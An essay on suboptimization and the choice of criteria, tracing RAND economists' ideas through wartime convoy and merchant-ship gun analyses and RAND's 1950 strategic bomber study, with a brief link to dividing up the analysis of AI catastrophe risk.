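# Suboptimization and the choice of criteria, from military systems analysis to AI catastrophe

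## What suboptimization and the criterion problem are

Suboptimization means choosing the best option for one part of a larger problem, below the level where somebody sets the final goal. *Suboptimization*, a Principia Cybernetica Web glossary entry with a definition from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, gives the example of finding the best way to run a city's streetcars when the city's real aim is good public transport as a whole. To call any option best, a planner needs a criterion, which is a test that ranks the options, such as passengers carried per dollar. The criterion problem is the difficulty of choosing a criterion that leads toward the real goal, or higher-level objective. A streetcar timetable might score very well on passengers per dollar by taking riders off the buses, without improving public transport as a whole.

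Economists at the RAND Corporation worked out both ideas in the early 1950s. RAND began in December 1945 as a project under contract to the Douglas Aircraft Company, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research. It became an independent nonprofit in May 1948. RAND says its name is short for "research and development" and that its first client was the US Air Force.

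The Air Force wanted more of the help scientists had given it during the Second World War, when operations research developed. Operations research used scientific method to improve existing operations, and its problems were often fairly well defined. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955) described a typical one, which was to choose the formation bombers should fly in to attack targets deep in Germany. The planes, bombs, targets and enemy defenses were all given, and the obvious test was to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. Systems analysis was RAND's extension of these methods to forces and policies years in the future, when hardly anything is given. In *An Introduction to Systems Analysis*, Hoag (1956) defined it for a visiting Air Force group as a systematic examination of a problem of choice, with each step explicit wherever possible.

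Charles Hitch, the economist behind much of this, taught at Oxford for thirteen years and then founded RAND's economics division, according to INFORMS's biography of him. He later ran the Pentagon's budget reforms under President Kennedy and became president of the University of California. Earlier, in 1939, he and Robert Hall published the results of asking businessmen how they set prices. Hitch learned that most of them knew little or nothing about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, though economic theory assumed they were weighing it. Roland McKean had a doctorate from the University of Chicago and worked at RAND from 1951 to 1963, according to *McKean, Roland N*, an entry in FRASER, the digital library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

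### Criteria as substitutes

*What Is the Best System?*, a six-author RAND paper from January 1951, is the earliest statement of the criterion problem that Watts found for *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017). It argues that choosing the best weapons for intercontinental air war would require a measure of "social utility" that nobody had or knew how to derive. It concludes that analysts would have to make do with partial tests and use judgment to choose them.

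In practice many analysts skipped the judgment. Hitch (1953) complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* that they used the first plausible measure that came to mind, or tried several and compromised between the results. He thought this a serious failing, because even a correct calculation answers the wrong question if the criterion is wrong. In a lecture that April, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) elaborated Hitch's argument and explained step by step how wrong criteria arise.

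McKean began with the word "efficient" and pointed out that whether something is efficient depends on the ends one chooses. By the law of conservation of energy, all the energy that goes into a steam engine comes out in some form, so every engine is 100 percent efficient if all its output counts as useful. An engine that wastes fuel may still make good profits for its owner, so it can be inefficient at using fuel but efficient at making money.

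Ideally, analysts would measure those ends directly, such as total utility for a person, profit for a firm, or welfare for a government. They almost never can, so they use what McKean called a "proximate" indicator, which is easier to measure and which they hope moves with the end they care about. His running example was a firm that makes industrial machinery and wants to compare ways of delivering parts to its customers. It could rank the methods by expected profit. If it cannot project profit that finely, it could look for the most revenue at a given cost, the most deliveries at a given cost, or the lowest cost of making a specified set of deliveries. Each criterion is easier to measure than the one before it but less closely connected with profit.

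Even "maximize profits", the criterion at the top of the list, does not always determine which policy to choose. Suppose one policy offers higher profits now and lower profits later, a second offers the reverse, and a third offers higher profits in every period but with a risk of ruinous loss. The choice depends on how the managers feel about risk and about waiting, and McKean thought analysts knew no more about that than about an individual's utility.

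He illustrated a bad criterion with a joke. A motorist near Chicago, tired of a motorcycle policeman's speed trap, modified his car to do 120 miles an hour. He let the policeman gain on him, then sped away. Bystanders found the policeman unconscious beside a tree and his smashed motorcycle. When they revived him, he said that his machine had suddenly stopped and he had got off to see what was wrong. The policeman had been judging his own speed by how fast he was closing on the car, which works well enough while the car holds a steady speed. Many criteria similarly work until something they leave out changes.

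### Incomplete optimization and suboptimization

McKean separated two ways in which an analysis falls short, and the distinction is worth keeping because they call for different repairs.

A full optimization would compare every possible use of one's resources, under every event outside one's control, by the true measure of what one wants. No study does any of this, so all optimization is incomplete in practice. Studies consider too few options, as when the machinery firm compares railroad shipment with its own trucks and leaves out air freight. Listing the close substitutes does not solve this, because everything a firm might buy competes for the same money, including the bookkeepers and overhead cranes McKean mentions.

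A study also considers too few contingencies. If management moves the plant or sales boom on the West Coast, the ranking of trucks and trains can reverse. In an example Hitch gave later, an analyst makes a single best guess on each of ten uncertain matters, and each guess has a 60 percent chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent, so the analysis almost certainly describes a future that will not happen.

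The last shortfall is the imperfect criterion. The firm cannot trace each delivery method's effect on sales and profits, so it chooses the cheapest method that delivers within 48 hours. McKean concluded from these shortfalls that nobody can show that incomplete optimization leads, in general, toward the goal, and that some of it may do worse than flipping coins.

Suboptimization is incomplete optimization that comes from dividing up decisions. McKean defined it as choosing from a relatively narrow list of options at an administrative level other than the highest. For example, a government splits its budget among departments, each department splits its share among projects, and each project manager chooses equipment. A household does something similar when it sets a yearly clothing budget and later picks a suit.

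Suppose a woman owns a small firm and makes every decision in it. If she overlooks air freight and fails to foresee a boom in the West, her optimization is incomplete. Then she hires a delivery manager and gives him a target. He may examine every delivery method, foresee everything relevant, and meet his target at the lowest possible cost, yet still leave her poorer because the target covered only part of what she wanted. Someone has to examine the target, since more care or computing power on his part would not help. McKean listed several doubtful targets from ordinary offices: sales per dollar of selling expense, rejected pieces per month, and letters written per typist. A foreman, for example, can bring rejected pieces close to zero by running the production line very slowly.

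Suboptimizing means making a decision that is part of a larger one, however good or bad that decision is, whereas "suboptimal" usually just means "less than the best". A chief executive who makes a poor decision about the whole company has made a suboptimal choice without suboptimizing, since she has nobody above her. The streetcar planner is suboptimizing even if his timetable is perfect and is also the best thing for the city. Principia Cybernetica Web warns, though, that solving all the partial problems will usually not optimize the whole, because one could do better by treating the parts and their connections together.

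### Delivering machine parts

The delivery manager's job is to get parts to all customers within 48 hours as cheaply as he can. McKean described what the manager's own accounts would miss but gave no figures. The figures below, in thousands of dollars a year, are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Own trucks | Railroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the delivery department's accounts | 100 | 110 |
| Extra value the trucks would have in another department | 10 | 0 |
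| Dearer freight for other departments' shipments | 20 | 0 |
| Advertising on the sides of the trucks | −5 | 0 |
| Cost to the firm | 125 | 110 |

On his own accounts the manager picks trucks and saves the department 10. The firm loses 15.

In the first row, the firm already owns some idle trucks, and the manager counts their sale price as their cost. But the cost of using something is whatever one gives up by using it, so if another department could put the trucks to better use, the sale price is too low. Next, the parts that now go by truck used to help fill railroad cars. Without them, other departments must ship their goods in part-filled cars and pay a higher rate. The advertising is a real gain, but it belongs to the sales department. The higher freight charges and the advertising are spillovers, which are costs or benefits that a decision about one part creates for another. Economists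 had long studied spillovers between firms and the public, such as the extra laundry that a factory's neighbors must pay for when it burns soft coal.

Spillovers can also favor the local choice. McKean noted that owning trucks might give the firm more freedom in placing new plants. If that freedom were worth 30 a year, trucks would cost the firm 95, less than the railroad, and the delivery manager would have made the right choice by luck.

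The target omits whether parts arrive reliably and undamaged, which customers also care about, and a manager whose only instruction is "48 hours, cheaply" has an incentive to skimp on both. McKean said the manager should use the test that top executives would use if they had to oversee this particular problem. This is a sound point of view, but it does not supply the measurements, and top executives would struggle with some of them too.

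A firm is also the easy case because markets put prices on most of what it uses, so each department knows roughly what its resources are worth elsewhere. A government has far fewer such prices. It can create some, as the US Navy did when it began charging military units for clothing and printing that had been free. McKean thought this would work only where it brought the lower level's interests into line with the higher level's. Soldiers who buy uniforms from an allowance will take care of them, much as the Defense Department would wish, but if they also have to buy hand grenades from it, they may economize in ways the department would not want.

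Hitch reported a real military case with the same flaw. Air Force doctrine armed certain interceptors to have a 50 percent chance of destroying a bomber they met, which looked excellent by Second World War standards. A RAND study of the whole air defense system found that getting one interceptor into firing position cost so much that even lavish armament would add little to the total cost. Saving on armament therefore made sense only when armament was considered alone. More armament would raise the system's power to destroy bombers by nearly half, while reducing the aircraft's performance by about 5 percent.

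### Why nobody can avoid it

Analysts have to divide problems up because a whole problem has too many combinations to compare. Hitch showed this with a bomber development problem. Even when cut to ten variables, it included the plane's speed, range and altitude, the number and location of its bases, and the enemy's defenses. If each variable can take only two values, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With four values each, there are 4¹⁰, or more than a million. The wartime formation problem, simplified just as much, had at most sixteen combinations. Faster computers only partly solve this, because people still have to find the data for each case.

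Broadening a study also means leaving out some detail, and Hitch pointed out that nearly all scientific progress has come from people working on very narrow problems. An engineer looking for materials to withstand the heat of a rocket engine gains nothing by considering how likely small wars are.

A sufficiently broad problem has no usable criterion. McKean (1961), in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, rejected treating every defense purchase as a contribution to a single program named "national security", because nobody has any idea what a unit of national security is. So the analyst must choose between the right goal, which is too broad to measure, and narrower tests that can be measured but may mislead. Different people also make linked decisions at different times, whatever the analyst would prefer. McKean concluded in 1953 that "we have to live with" suboptimization.

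Suboptimizing well requires choosing how to divide a problem as carefully as choosing the criteria. Hitch called this an art and gave two examples from the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. Analysts could not decide whether to base bombers overseas or at home by considering the command alone, because foreign bases had political value and vulnerabilities that mattered far beyond it. But once the government had decided to keep some bombers at home, the choice between building longer-range planes and refueling smaller ones in the air had no large effects elsewhere, so analysts could safely choose the option that destroyed the most targets for the money.

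AI catastrophe, meaning very large and lasting harm that AI causes or enables, is also too big to study as a whole. Analysts therefore divide it into steps, risk domains, safeguards or institutions and judge each piece by its own test. Whether a good score on one test makes catastrophe less likely depends on what happens in the other pieces, the kind of information that the delivery manager's accounts left out.

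## Merchant-ship guns and convoy size in the Second World War

Even in wartime operations research, where the problems were fairly well defined, the answer could depend on the choice of criterion. In *Methods of Operations Research*, Morse and Kimball (1951) described two such cases from the war at sea. Both had worked in the US Navy's operations research group, and their book first appeared in classified form just after the war. They wrote that choosing the criteria often solves much of the problem.

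### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, air attacks in the Mediterranean seriously damaged many British merchant ships. The obvious remedy was to give the ships antiaircraft guns and crews, and the British equipped some of them. But the guns were expensive and other units needed them too. The gunners had little training, and one gun had very little chance of hitting a plane. People argued about the program for nearly a year before anyone analyzed the reports from ships attacked by planes. The reports showed that the guns shot down the attacker in only about 4 percent of attacks.

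The guns looked like a waste by that test, but the British had installed them to protect ships, and a gunner who misses can still spoil a pilot's aim. The analysts compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no gun or did not use it. Firing cut the chance that the ship would sink by more than half. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), a blog post on wartime operations research, puts the chance in level bombing attacks at 25 percent without gunfire and 10 percent with it. On those figures, gunfire in a hundred attacks would bring down about four planes and save about fifteen ships.

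This was not an experiment, and the ships that fired may have had more warning or better crews, either of which would have helped them survive anyway. Morse and Kimball warned elsewhere in the book that naive statistics about uncontrolled operations can lead to serious errors. They concluded that the guns had more than paid for themselves, but they did not estimate what the same guns could have done at a port or an airfield. The delivery manager made a similar omission when he priced his idle trucks at what they would sell for.

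They did compare costs with savings for antitorpedo nets, which hung from booms along a ship's sides. The nets could stop about 85 percent of the Germans' electric torpedoes and 20 percent of their air-driven ones. About 60 percent of the torpedoes were electric, so the nets would stop 59 percent of all torpedoes that struck them. The nets covered three-quarters of the ship, which reduced the overall protection to 44 percent.

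That sounds far better than shooting down 4 percent of aircraft, but the nets were costly and slowed the ships. About 600 ships had them before there was enough experience to judge the program. By then German submarines had torpedoed 25 of those ships, only ten of which were definitely using their nets at the time. Analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, so the analysts recommended fitting no more.

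### The size of convoys

A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sail together, usually with warships as escorts. *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, part of a US Navy report on the war, explains that the basic advantage of convoys is that they give submarines fewer chances to find targets. If each convoy has n ships, a submarine will meet only about 1/n as many convoys as it would have met single ships.

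The best size for a convoy was disputed. The evidence in Morse and Kimball comes from attacks in the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942, after U-boats had begun to hunt in packs and before the Allies had small aircraft carriers to send with convoys. The number of merchant ships lost per attack was about the same across a nearly threefold range of convoy sizes. Someone who judged convoys by losses per attack would conclude that large ones gave no extra protection.

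But the same loss is a smaller share of a larger convoy. Morse and Kimball held that the correct criterion was the percentage of all ships crossing the ocean that were lost. As an invented example, suppose 400 ships have to cross, U-boats attack every convoy once, and each attack sinks four ships. Ten convoys of 40 would lose 40 ships, or 10 percent, while five convoys of 80 would lose 20, or 5 percent. This assumes that U-boats find a large convoy about as often as a small one, and Naval Gazing reports that large convoys were only very slightly easier to spot.

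Larger convoys also allowed the navy to pool its escorts. Let c be the number of escorts with a convoy and n now the number of U-boats in the attacking pack. Within the middle range of the data, the analysts found roughly that

- merchant ships lost per attack were proportional to n/c;
- U-boats lost per attack were proportional to n × c;
- U-boats lost per merchant ship lost, which they called the exchange rate, were therefore proportional to c².

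Pack size cancels out of the last line, while escorts count twice because they both save merchant ships and sink U-boats. If the ten convoys in the example had six escorts each, the five larger convoys could have twelve each. An attack would then sink two merchant ships instead of four, and total merchant losses would fall to ten ships, or 2.5 percent. If the smaller convoys sank one U-boat per attack, the larger ones would sink two. Total U-boat losses would stay at ten, but the Germans would sink a quarter as many merchant ships.

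The relationship with escorts was the least certain part. Convoys with different numbers of escorts had also tended to meet packs of different sizes, so the figures were erratic, and the rule seemed to fail for a convoy with a single escort. With half as many convoys to attack, the Germans might also respond by sending twice as many U-boats against each one. In the example, losses would then rise from ten ships to 20, still half of the original 40.

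The authorities increased the average size of convoys, and with it the average number of escorts. Morse and Kimball reported that the gain was much greater than the analysts had predicted, because the exchange rate became so bad for the Germans that the U-boats stopped attacking the North Atlantic convoys and went elsewhere.

But other things were changing at the same time. Watts traced the Allied victory of spring 1943 to codebreaking and to better and more numerous antisubmarine forces, including larger escort groups. When British codebreakers were reading German naval messages, the Allies could steer convoys around the U-boats. During ten days in March 1943 when the codebreakers could not read the messages, two convoys lost 22 of their 90 merchant ships. That month the U-boats sank about five merchant ships in the North Atlantic for each submarine they lost. By May they were losing nearly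 two submarines for each ship they sank, and the German command withdrew them. Larger convoys probably helped, but these figures do not show how much.

### Keeping the ships in harbor

In *Fallacies in Operations Research*, an address to the Operations Research Society of America, Koopman (1956) discussed how analysts go wrong in choosing criteria. He raised an objection that also applies to the convoy criterion, using the example of the screen, a formation of warships that guards other ships against submarines. The proposed test of a screen's defensive value was the probability that it would stop enemy submarines from getting through.

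In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) agreed with most of the address but thought this test looked casually chosen, which was his usual complaint about criteria. He pointed out that keeping all the ships in harbor would probably minimize penetrations. An analyst could rule that out by adding a constraint, meaning a condition that every option must satisfy. The test would then favor extremely dense screens, but these need so many warships that there could be only a few of them, and too few merchant ships might get across the Atlantic. Another constraint might fix that too, but Hitch advised analysts to distrust any criterion that needs one constraint after another to keep it from giving absurd answers.

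Constraints such as the delivery manager's 48 hours are ordinary, but relying on them to repair a criterion is dangerous because analysts add them only when they notice something absurd. Nobody would accept advice to keep the fleet in port, but advice to use screens that are 20 percent too dense would look reasonable, so nobody would think of adding a constraint.

Hitch wanted the test for a screen to match the reason for having one, which was to increase the flow of war shipping. *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness* takes the same view of antisubmarine warfare as a whole. It points out that if every ship could always dodge the submarines, the detours would still slow shipping appreciably, so the submarines would do some damage without sinking anything.

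Hitch allowed that the penetration test might suit some narrow problems in which other people had already settled most of the conditions. If a commander has fixed which ships will sail, when, and with how many escorts, it makes sense to arrange those escorts to let the fewest submarines through.

A screen can also be used to attack, and Hitch said it was hard to think of a practical problem in which only defense mattered. He warned against finding the best formation for each purpose and then somehow combining the two. A formation halfway between a tight guard and a wide search might do both jobs badly. He suggested finding a common measure for both purposes, or looking for a formation that was close to the best for each, which might mean inventing a new one.

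Morse and Kimball had an example of a common measure. They compared several uses of British patrol aircraft in the second half of 1942 by the number of merchant ships each use saved. To include attacks on submarines, they estimated that sinking one U-boat saved six to eight ships. The results per hundred flights were:

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat of attack | about 30 |
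| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

They advised that if only a few aircraft were available, these should protect threatened convoys, and that if there were more, it would probably be worth sending some to the Bay of Biscay. Someone who counted only U-boats sunk would have given the convoy escorts almost no credit.

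Hitch's argument about the screen also applies to the convoy criterion, since a fleet that never sails loses zero percent of its ships. The percentage also doesn't count the time ships spend waiting in port while a large convoy assembles. Naval Gazing adds that large convoys were generally slower, because ships lose speed keeping their positions, and that they put more strain on ports. Morse and Kimball considered such side effects, writing that analysts needed to know how ships behave in port and in convoy to see that larger convoys would do no harm of this kind, but they gave no figures for the delays.

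Whether a delay matters depends partly on how far ahead one looks. In another invented example, suppose there are 1,000 ships, with no replacements, and each carries one load per crossing. In small convoys, each surviving ship makes twelve crossings a year, and 4 percent of the ships are lost on each crossing. In large convoys, each surviving ship makes only ten crossings a year, but 2 percent are lost on each.

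| | Small convoys | Large convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Loads delivered in the first year | 9,300 | 9,000 |
| Ships left after one year | 610 | 820 |
| Loads delivered in the second year | 5,700 | 7,300 |
| Loads delivered over two years | 15,000 | 16,300 |

Large convoys lose a smaller percentage of ships from the first day, but small convoys deliver more cargo over the first year. Over two years, large convoys deliver more. A country about to run out of food or fuel might reasonably care most about the first year.

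New ships would shift the balance again. According to figures Watts cites, the Allies lost about 1.5 million gross tons of shipping worldwide from January through April 1943, while American shipyards built about 3.5 million. When shipyards can replace losses that quickly, saving a ship adds less to future deliveries, though its crew's lives matter just as much.

The recommendation was probably still good. The war lasted for years, and in the example large convoys do better over two years even though each ship makes a sixth fewer crossings. But if the delays had been much worse, the percentage of ships lost would not have reflected them.

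### Learning from combat

Wartime analysts could often replace a poor criterion quickly because the same kinds of operation happened repeatedly. Once somebody asked the better question of whether ships that fired their guns were more likely to survive, the analysts could find the answer in existing reports on earlier attacks. The authority in charge of convoys had requested the convoy study, so it could try larger convoys, compare the losses with the prediction, and then make the change standard.

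Commanders could also follow a measure from month to month. British aircraft hunted U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, which most German submarines in the Atlantic crossed on their way out and back. To judge the search, analysts used the sweep rate, the area of ocean that one aircraft effectively searched in an hour:

sweep rate = (contacts × area searched) / (hours flown × U-boats in the area)

This rate is a better test than the number of contacts, which rises whenever there are more U-boats to find or more planes looking for them. In the first half of 1942 the rate was around 300 square miles per hour. Then the Germans fitted receivers that could detect the planes' radar, and by late summer the rate had fallen to about a fifth of that. From the start of 1943 the British fitted a different radar that those receivers could not detect. The rate had recovered by midsummer, but it dropped again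 in the fall when the Germans had new receivers. Planners who had misjudged the value of a radar set could therefore find out within months.

Combat results could also mislead. In another region, patrol aircraft made most of their submarine contacts close to shore because three-quarters of the flying was there. Per hour flown, the inshore zone produced only a tenth as many contacts as the outermost zone, which got less than 1 percent of the flying. An officer who looked only at total contacts might have sent even more planes inshore. After the officers moved some flights outward, the submarines there became more wary, and the outer zone's advantage in contacts per hour shrank to about three to one. Even then, the officers could not decide where to send aircraft from contacts alone, because the aircraft had other duties that favored staying near shore.

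The convoy trials confirmed that larger convoys lost a smaller percentage of their ships, but they could not show that this percentage was the right thing to measure. To establish that, somebody would have had to compare how much cargo arrived.

Morse and Kimball expected slower progress with large battles, which happen seldom and depend on many things at once. RAND's analysts faced an extreme case, advising on bombers that would not fly for years, for a nuclear war nobody had ever fought, against an enemy who would also have years to prepare. If they chose a poor criterion, they would have no monthly figures to help them find the mistake before the Air Force had spent the money. Peacetime exercises, which Morse and Kimball strongly recommended, could measure how accurately crews bombed, but accuracy was only part of the problem.

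## RAND's 1950 study of strategic bombers

RAND's first big attempt to give this kind of advice was the Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis, which the mathematician Edwin Paxson and his team finished in March 1950. They recommended that the Air Force buy cheap propeller-driven bombers for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union, but the Air Force bought jets instead. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, calls the study "a debacle". Watts thinks the Air Force was right to reject the advice. He blames the criteria, the assumed budget and the imagined war, though these were not equally at fault.

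### The plan for a science of warfare

Paxson's ambition went back to Warren Weaver, who had run the government's Applied Mathematics Panel during the war. In January 1946 Weaver wrote a classified essay on a general mathematical theory of air warfare. He wanted to measure "military worth", which he thought of as something like profit, the largest possible excess of return over cost. In 1947, according to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, he told a conference of social scientists that RAND wanted to see how far it could use numbers to compare one gadget, tactic or strategy with another.

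John Williams, who later headed RAND's mathematics department, argued that scientific methods had worked on small, isolated parts of war and might therefore work on war as a whole. This inference was weak, because the wartime problems had been much better defined and combat had soon tested the answers.

RAND began its bomber study in 1946 with planes that the Air Force already had or would have soon. The first team mostly worked out how weight, payload, engines and wing design affected one another. By June 1947, the team was also estimating the chances that a bomber would have a usable base, get past the defenses, find its target, release a working bomb, and hit the target. These estimates covered years up to 1955.

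Paxson, who had done operations research for the American bomber force in England, took over at about that time and set out to describe the whole attack in equations. Choosing the best airplane looked likely to take well over a hundred. He and his assistant Edward Quade studied duels between bombers and interceptors using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. They calculated that an interceptor in a certain position had a 60 percent chance of destroying the bomber. In the Second World War, interceptors in roughly that position had succeeded about 2 percent of the time, and wartime records made it possible to catch the mistake.

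### The narrower question

In June 1949 the Air Force asked RAND what diameter a new atomic bomb should have, and RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, used the request to press Paxson for results. In response, Paxson narrowed the problem by assuming a fixed amount of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in an atomic bomb, and a fixed budget to buy, operate and maintain a bomber force for four years. The team then looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in "an initial bombing strike".

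Even this version covered some 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and calculated the effects of dozens of variables. But Paxson posed the question so that every combination had the same budget and the war ended after one strike. Of the shortfalls McKean later described, the team largely avoided considering too few options, but they considered very few contingencies.

Hounshell adds that the analysis "ignored totally" how little fissile material the country had. This cannot be right as stated, because the problem statement that Watts quotes begins with a fixed amount of fissile material, though the team may have assumed an unrealistic amount.

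### Damage per dollar, per pound and per crew

Paxson's team ranked the combinations in three ways:

- by the damage they would do for a fixed cost, regardless of losses;
- by the damage they would do per pound of aircraft lost;
- by the damage they would do per aircrew lost, counting one crew to an airplane.

A turboprop that could make the trip without refueling came first in every ranking. A turboprop uses a turbine to turn a propeller, and it generally burns less fuel than a jet but flies more slowly. The best plane would weigh about 107,000 pounds at takeoff when ranked by cost or by pounds lost, and about 170,000 pounds when ranked by crews lost.

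Because the study fixed the cost, ranking bombers by damage per dollar was the same as ranking them by damage, so the warnings that RAND's economists later gave against ratios apply mainly to the two rankings that counted losses. The heavy bomber did better than the light one on damage per crew lost but worse on damage per pound of aircraft lost. The first result means that it must have lost fewer planes than the light bomber for the same damage. But it weighed 59 percent more, so to do better on pounds as well, it would have had to lose fewer than 63 planes for every 100 light ones. It therefore lost between 63 and 100 planes for every 100 light ones, assuming that the team counted each lost plane at its full starting weight.

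Suppose the figure was 80. Then for the same damage the Air Force would lose either 100 light bombers, weighing 10.7 million pounds in total, or 80 heavy ones, weighing 13.6 million. Using the heavy bomber would save 20 crews but lose 2.9 million more pounds of airplane, or 145,000 pounds per crew saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a crew, counting both its training and the lives of its members. Ranking the planes by only one of these losses gives the other no value. Paxson reported both results, which at least let the Air Force see that it had a choice.

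But this choice affected only the size of the bomber. If the turboprop was a mistake, the cause must be something all three rankings shared.

### One strike on a small budget

In June 1950 General George Kenney of the Air University, the Air Force's school for officers, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff to complain about RAND's "budget" bombers. He also had the university's staff prepare a detailed critique. The staff argued that with more money, jets would be more efficient than turboprops. They also objected that Paxson had given no value to bombers that survived the strike and could fly again, and they expected a study of several strikes to favor the jet.

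An example with invented numbers shows how either objection could reverse the result. Suppose the Air Force can afford 100 turboprops or 50 jets, and has 100 bombs for each strike. Before the planes reach their targets, the defenses shoot down half the turboprops but only a tenth of the jets. Every plane that drops its bomb gets home.

| Bombs on target | Turboprops | Jets |
|---|---|---|
| One strike | 50 | 45 |
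| Two strikes, with no new planes | 75 | about 86 |
| One strike, with twice the money | 50 | 90 |

Turboprops do better in a single strike. In a second strike the 50 surviving turboprops lose half their number again, while the 45 surviving jets lose only four or five, so the jets move ahead. Doubling the budget buys a hundred more turboprops, but there are no bombs for them to carry, though they might be useful as decoys. The same money could instead buy 50 more jets, and there are bombs for all of them. The top and bottom rows use the same criterion, the most damage from one strike, but the change of budget reverses the ranking.

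A surviving bomber's value depended on how many bombs were left for it to carry. Watts thinks Paxson's strike probably resembled TROJAN, a war plan of January 1949 that assigned 133 atomic bombs to targets in 70 Soviet cities. The United States had 170 bombs at the start of 1950 and 299 by the end. A strike of that size would have left 37 bombs in January, too few to repeat it, but 166 in December, more than enough. By 1959 the stockpile was above 12,000. So Paxson's treatment of survivors was nearly reasonable for the bombers of 1949 but poor for planes that would not fly until the mid-1950s.

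The study considered only a single strike, which also excluded other ways of using the force. Watts mentions a limited attack meant to make Moscow halt an offensive in Europe, and an attack on Soviet nuclear forces instead of cities. Even the most damaging first strike might not have won the war. *Strategic bombing and the thermonuclear breakthrough* (Lewis, 1981) judged that an atomic attack probably could not have knocked the Soviet Union out of a major war.

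### The hydrogen bomb

Paxson's team assumed that in 1960 the United States would still have only atomic bombs of the existing type, with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. President Truman announced a program to build a hydrogen bomb at the end of January 1950, when the study was nearly finished. According to American Heritage, RAND's physicists learned only in 1951 that the weapon looked feasible. Leaving it out was therefore mostly bad luck, but it was a large omission. The first production hydrogen bomb reached the Strategic Air Command in 1955, the same year as the B-52.

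Hydrogen bombs might not have made jets look better to Paxson. They removed the problem of scarce fissile material, since a single bomb could destroy the largest city. In the invented example, if the Air Force had twice the money and a bomb for every plane, it could buy 200 turboprops and get 100 bombs to their targets, or buy 100 jets and get 90 there.

The hydrogen bomb made the amount of damage a much less useful thing to maximize. In early 1952 a small RAND team that included Hitch calculated that 55 hydrogen bombs, each with the force of 20 million tons of TNT, would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Both fleets in the example could deliver more than 55 bombs. A planner choosing between them would have learned little from the extra damage either could do, and would have had more reason to ask how many planes could still take off if the Soviet Union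 attacked first.

### Whether the Air Force was right

The Air Force kept the jets it had already chosen. It had settled on a B-52 design with Boeing in October 1948 and ordered 87 medium-range B-47s that November, so following Paxson would have meant reversing those decisions. Around 2015 it still had 76 B-52s and expected to keep them until at least 2040. Watts writes that this long service "goes far to vindicate" the officers who rejected the turboprops.

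The B-52's long career is good evidence that the plane was worth buying, but weaker evidence about the decision in 1950. The surviving planes date from 1961 and 1962, and the Air Force has repeatedly modified them for jobs nobody had in mind in 1950, such as carrying precision weapons. The long career also does not show that jet engines were the right choice. The Soviet Tu-95, a turboprop bomber that also entered service in the 1950s, was still flying in the 2020s, although it is much larger than the planes Paxson recommended.

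The officers did not foresee all this any better than RAND did. Acquisition Talk's *B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian* quotes a history of the B-52 by Mark Mandeles, who notes that the Air Force did not get the plane it had expected when the program began. People disagreed about the requirements and kept revising them, and Mandeles thinks this helped by keeping the Air Force from settling on a design too soon. Some of the opposition to RAND also had little to do with the merits. Hounshell quotes the writer Fred Kaplan's remark that Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, "hated the study". They had hoped for a plane that would far outperform existing ones, and RAND offered them large numbers of something like a Second World War bomber.

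Paxson's budget was also more sensible than it looks now. In January 1949 Truman had proposed limiting defense spending to $14.3 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 1950. Some senior Air Force officers, including members of the board that planned the service's research and purchases, sympathized with RAND's efforts to save money. Three months after Paxson finished, North Korea invaded the South. The Defense Department's budget authority rose to more than $47 billion in the next fiscal year and more than $60 billion in the one after that.

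No analyst could reasonably have predicted this in March 1950, but the team could have repeated its calculations with two or three times the money. It could then have told the Air Force roughly how much spending it would take for jets to overtake turboprops, and the Air Force could have guessed for itself how much Congress would provide. The study covered 400,000 combinations of hardware, and the team could have dropped a few thousand of them to make room for a second budget.

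The team got a turboprop under all three of its criteria, so its choice among them did not affect the engine. The budget it assumed may explain much of the error, if the Air University staff were right that more money favored jets. The budget assumption was reasonable, but the team was wrong to rely on it alone. The hydrogen bomb mattered enormously for strategy, but it is not clear that including it in the analysis would have changed the choice of engine.

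The single strike is harder to excuse. It determined what the planes got credit for, as well as how the war was assumed to go, since Paxson had set out to maximize only the damage of an initial strike. To that extent the criterion was at fault, and trying different denominators could not fix it. RAND already knew enough in 1950 to correct this. In May 1948 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan had warned in a RAND paper that nobody could define military worth without considering the "total objectives" of military action. A RAND study of air defense had followed much the same principle a few months before.

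### The air defense study of 1948

In December 1946 General Carl Spaatz, the head of the Army Air Forces, proposed a detailed study of how to defend the United States against air attack, covering both the weapons and the economic feasibility of any defense. James Lipp, an aeronautical engineer, led the work, and RAND issued the revised version, known as RM-28, in February 1948. It was about ten pages long, half of them assumptions.

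The group began with national policy. They assumed that a central purpose of the United States must be to prevent a major war, since enough atomic weapons could make large parts of the world uninhabitable. They also assumed that American law and tradition would not allow a massive attack without warning or provocation, so the Soviet Union would probably strike first. Because one atomic bomb could destroy a city, a defense would have to be almost perfect. If a hundred bombers each attacked a different city and the defenders stopped 90 percent, the country would still lose ten cities.

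Lipp's group concluded that fully effective interception of a surprise attack between 1952 and 1960 would be "difficult or even impossible". They declined to recommend any defensive system, saying that nobody could tell whether one was desirable without considering the whole structure of international relations. They suggested that the government would get more protection for its money from a first-class intelligence service, and that the country would have to rely heavily on keeping its own atomic forces at full strength and constantly ready.

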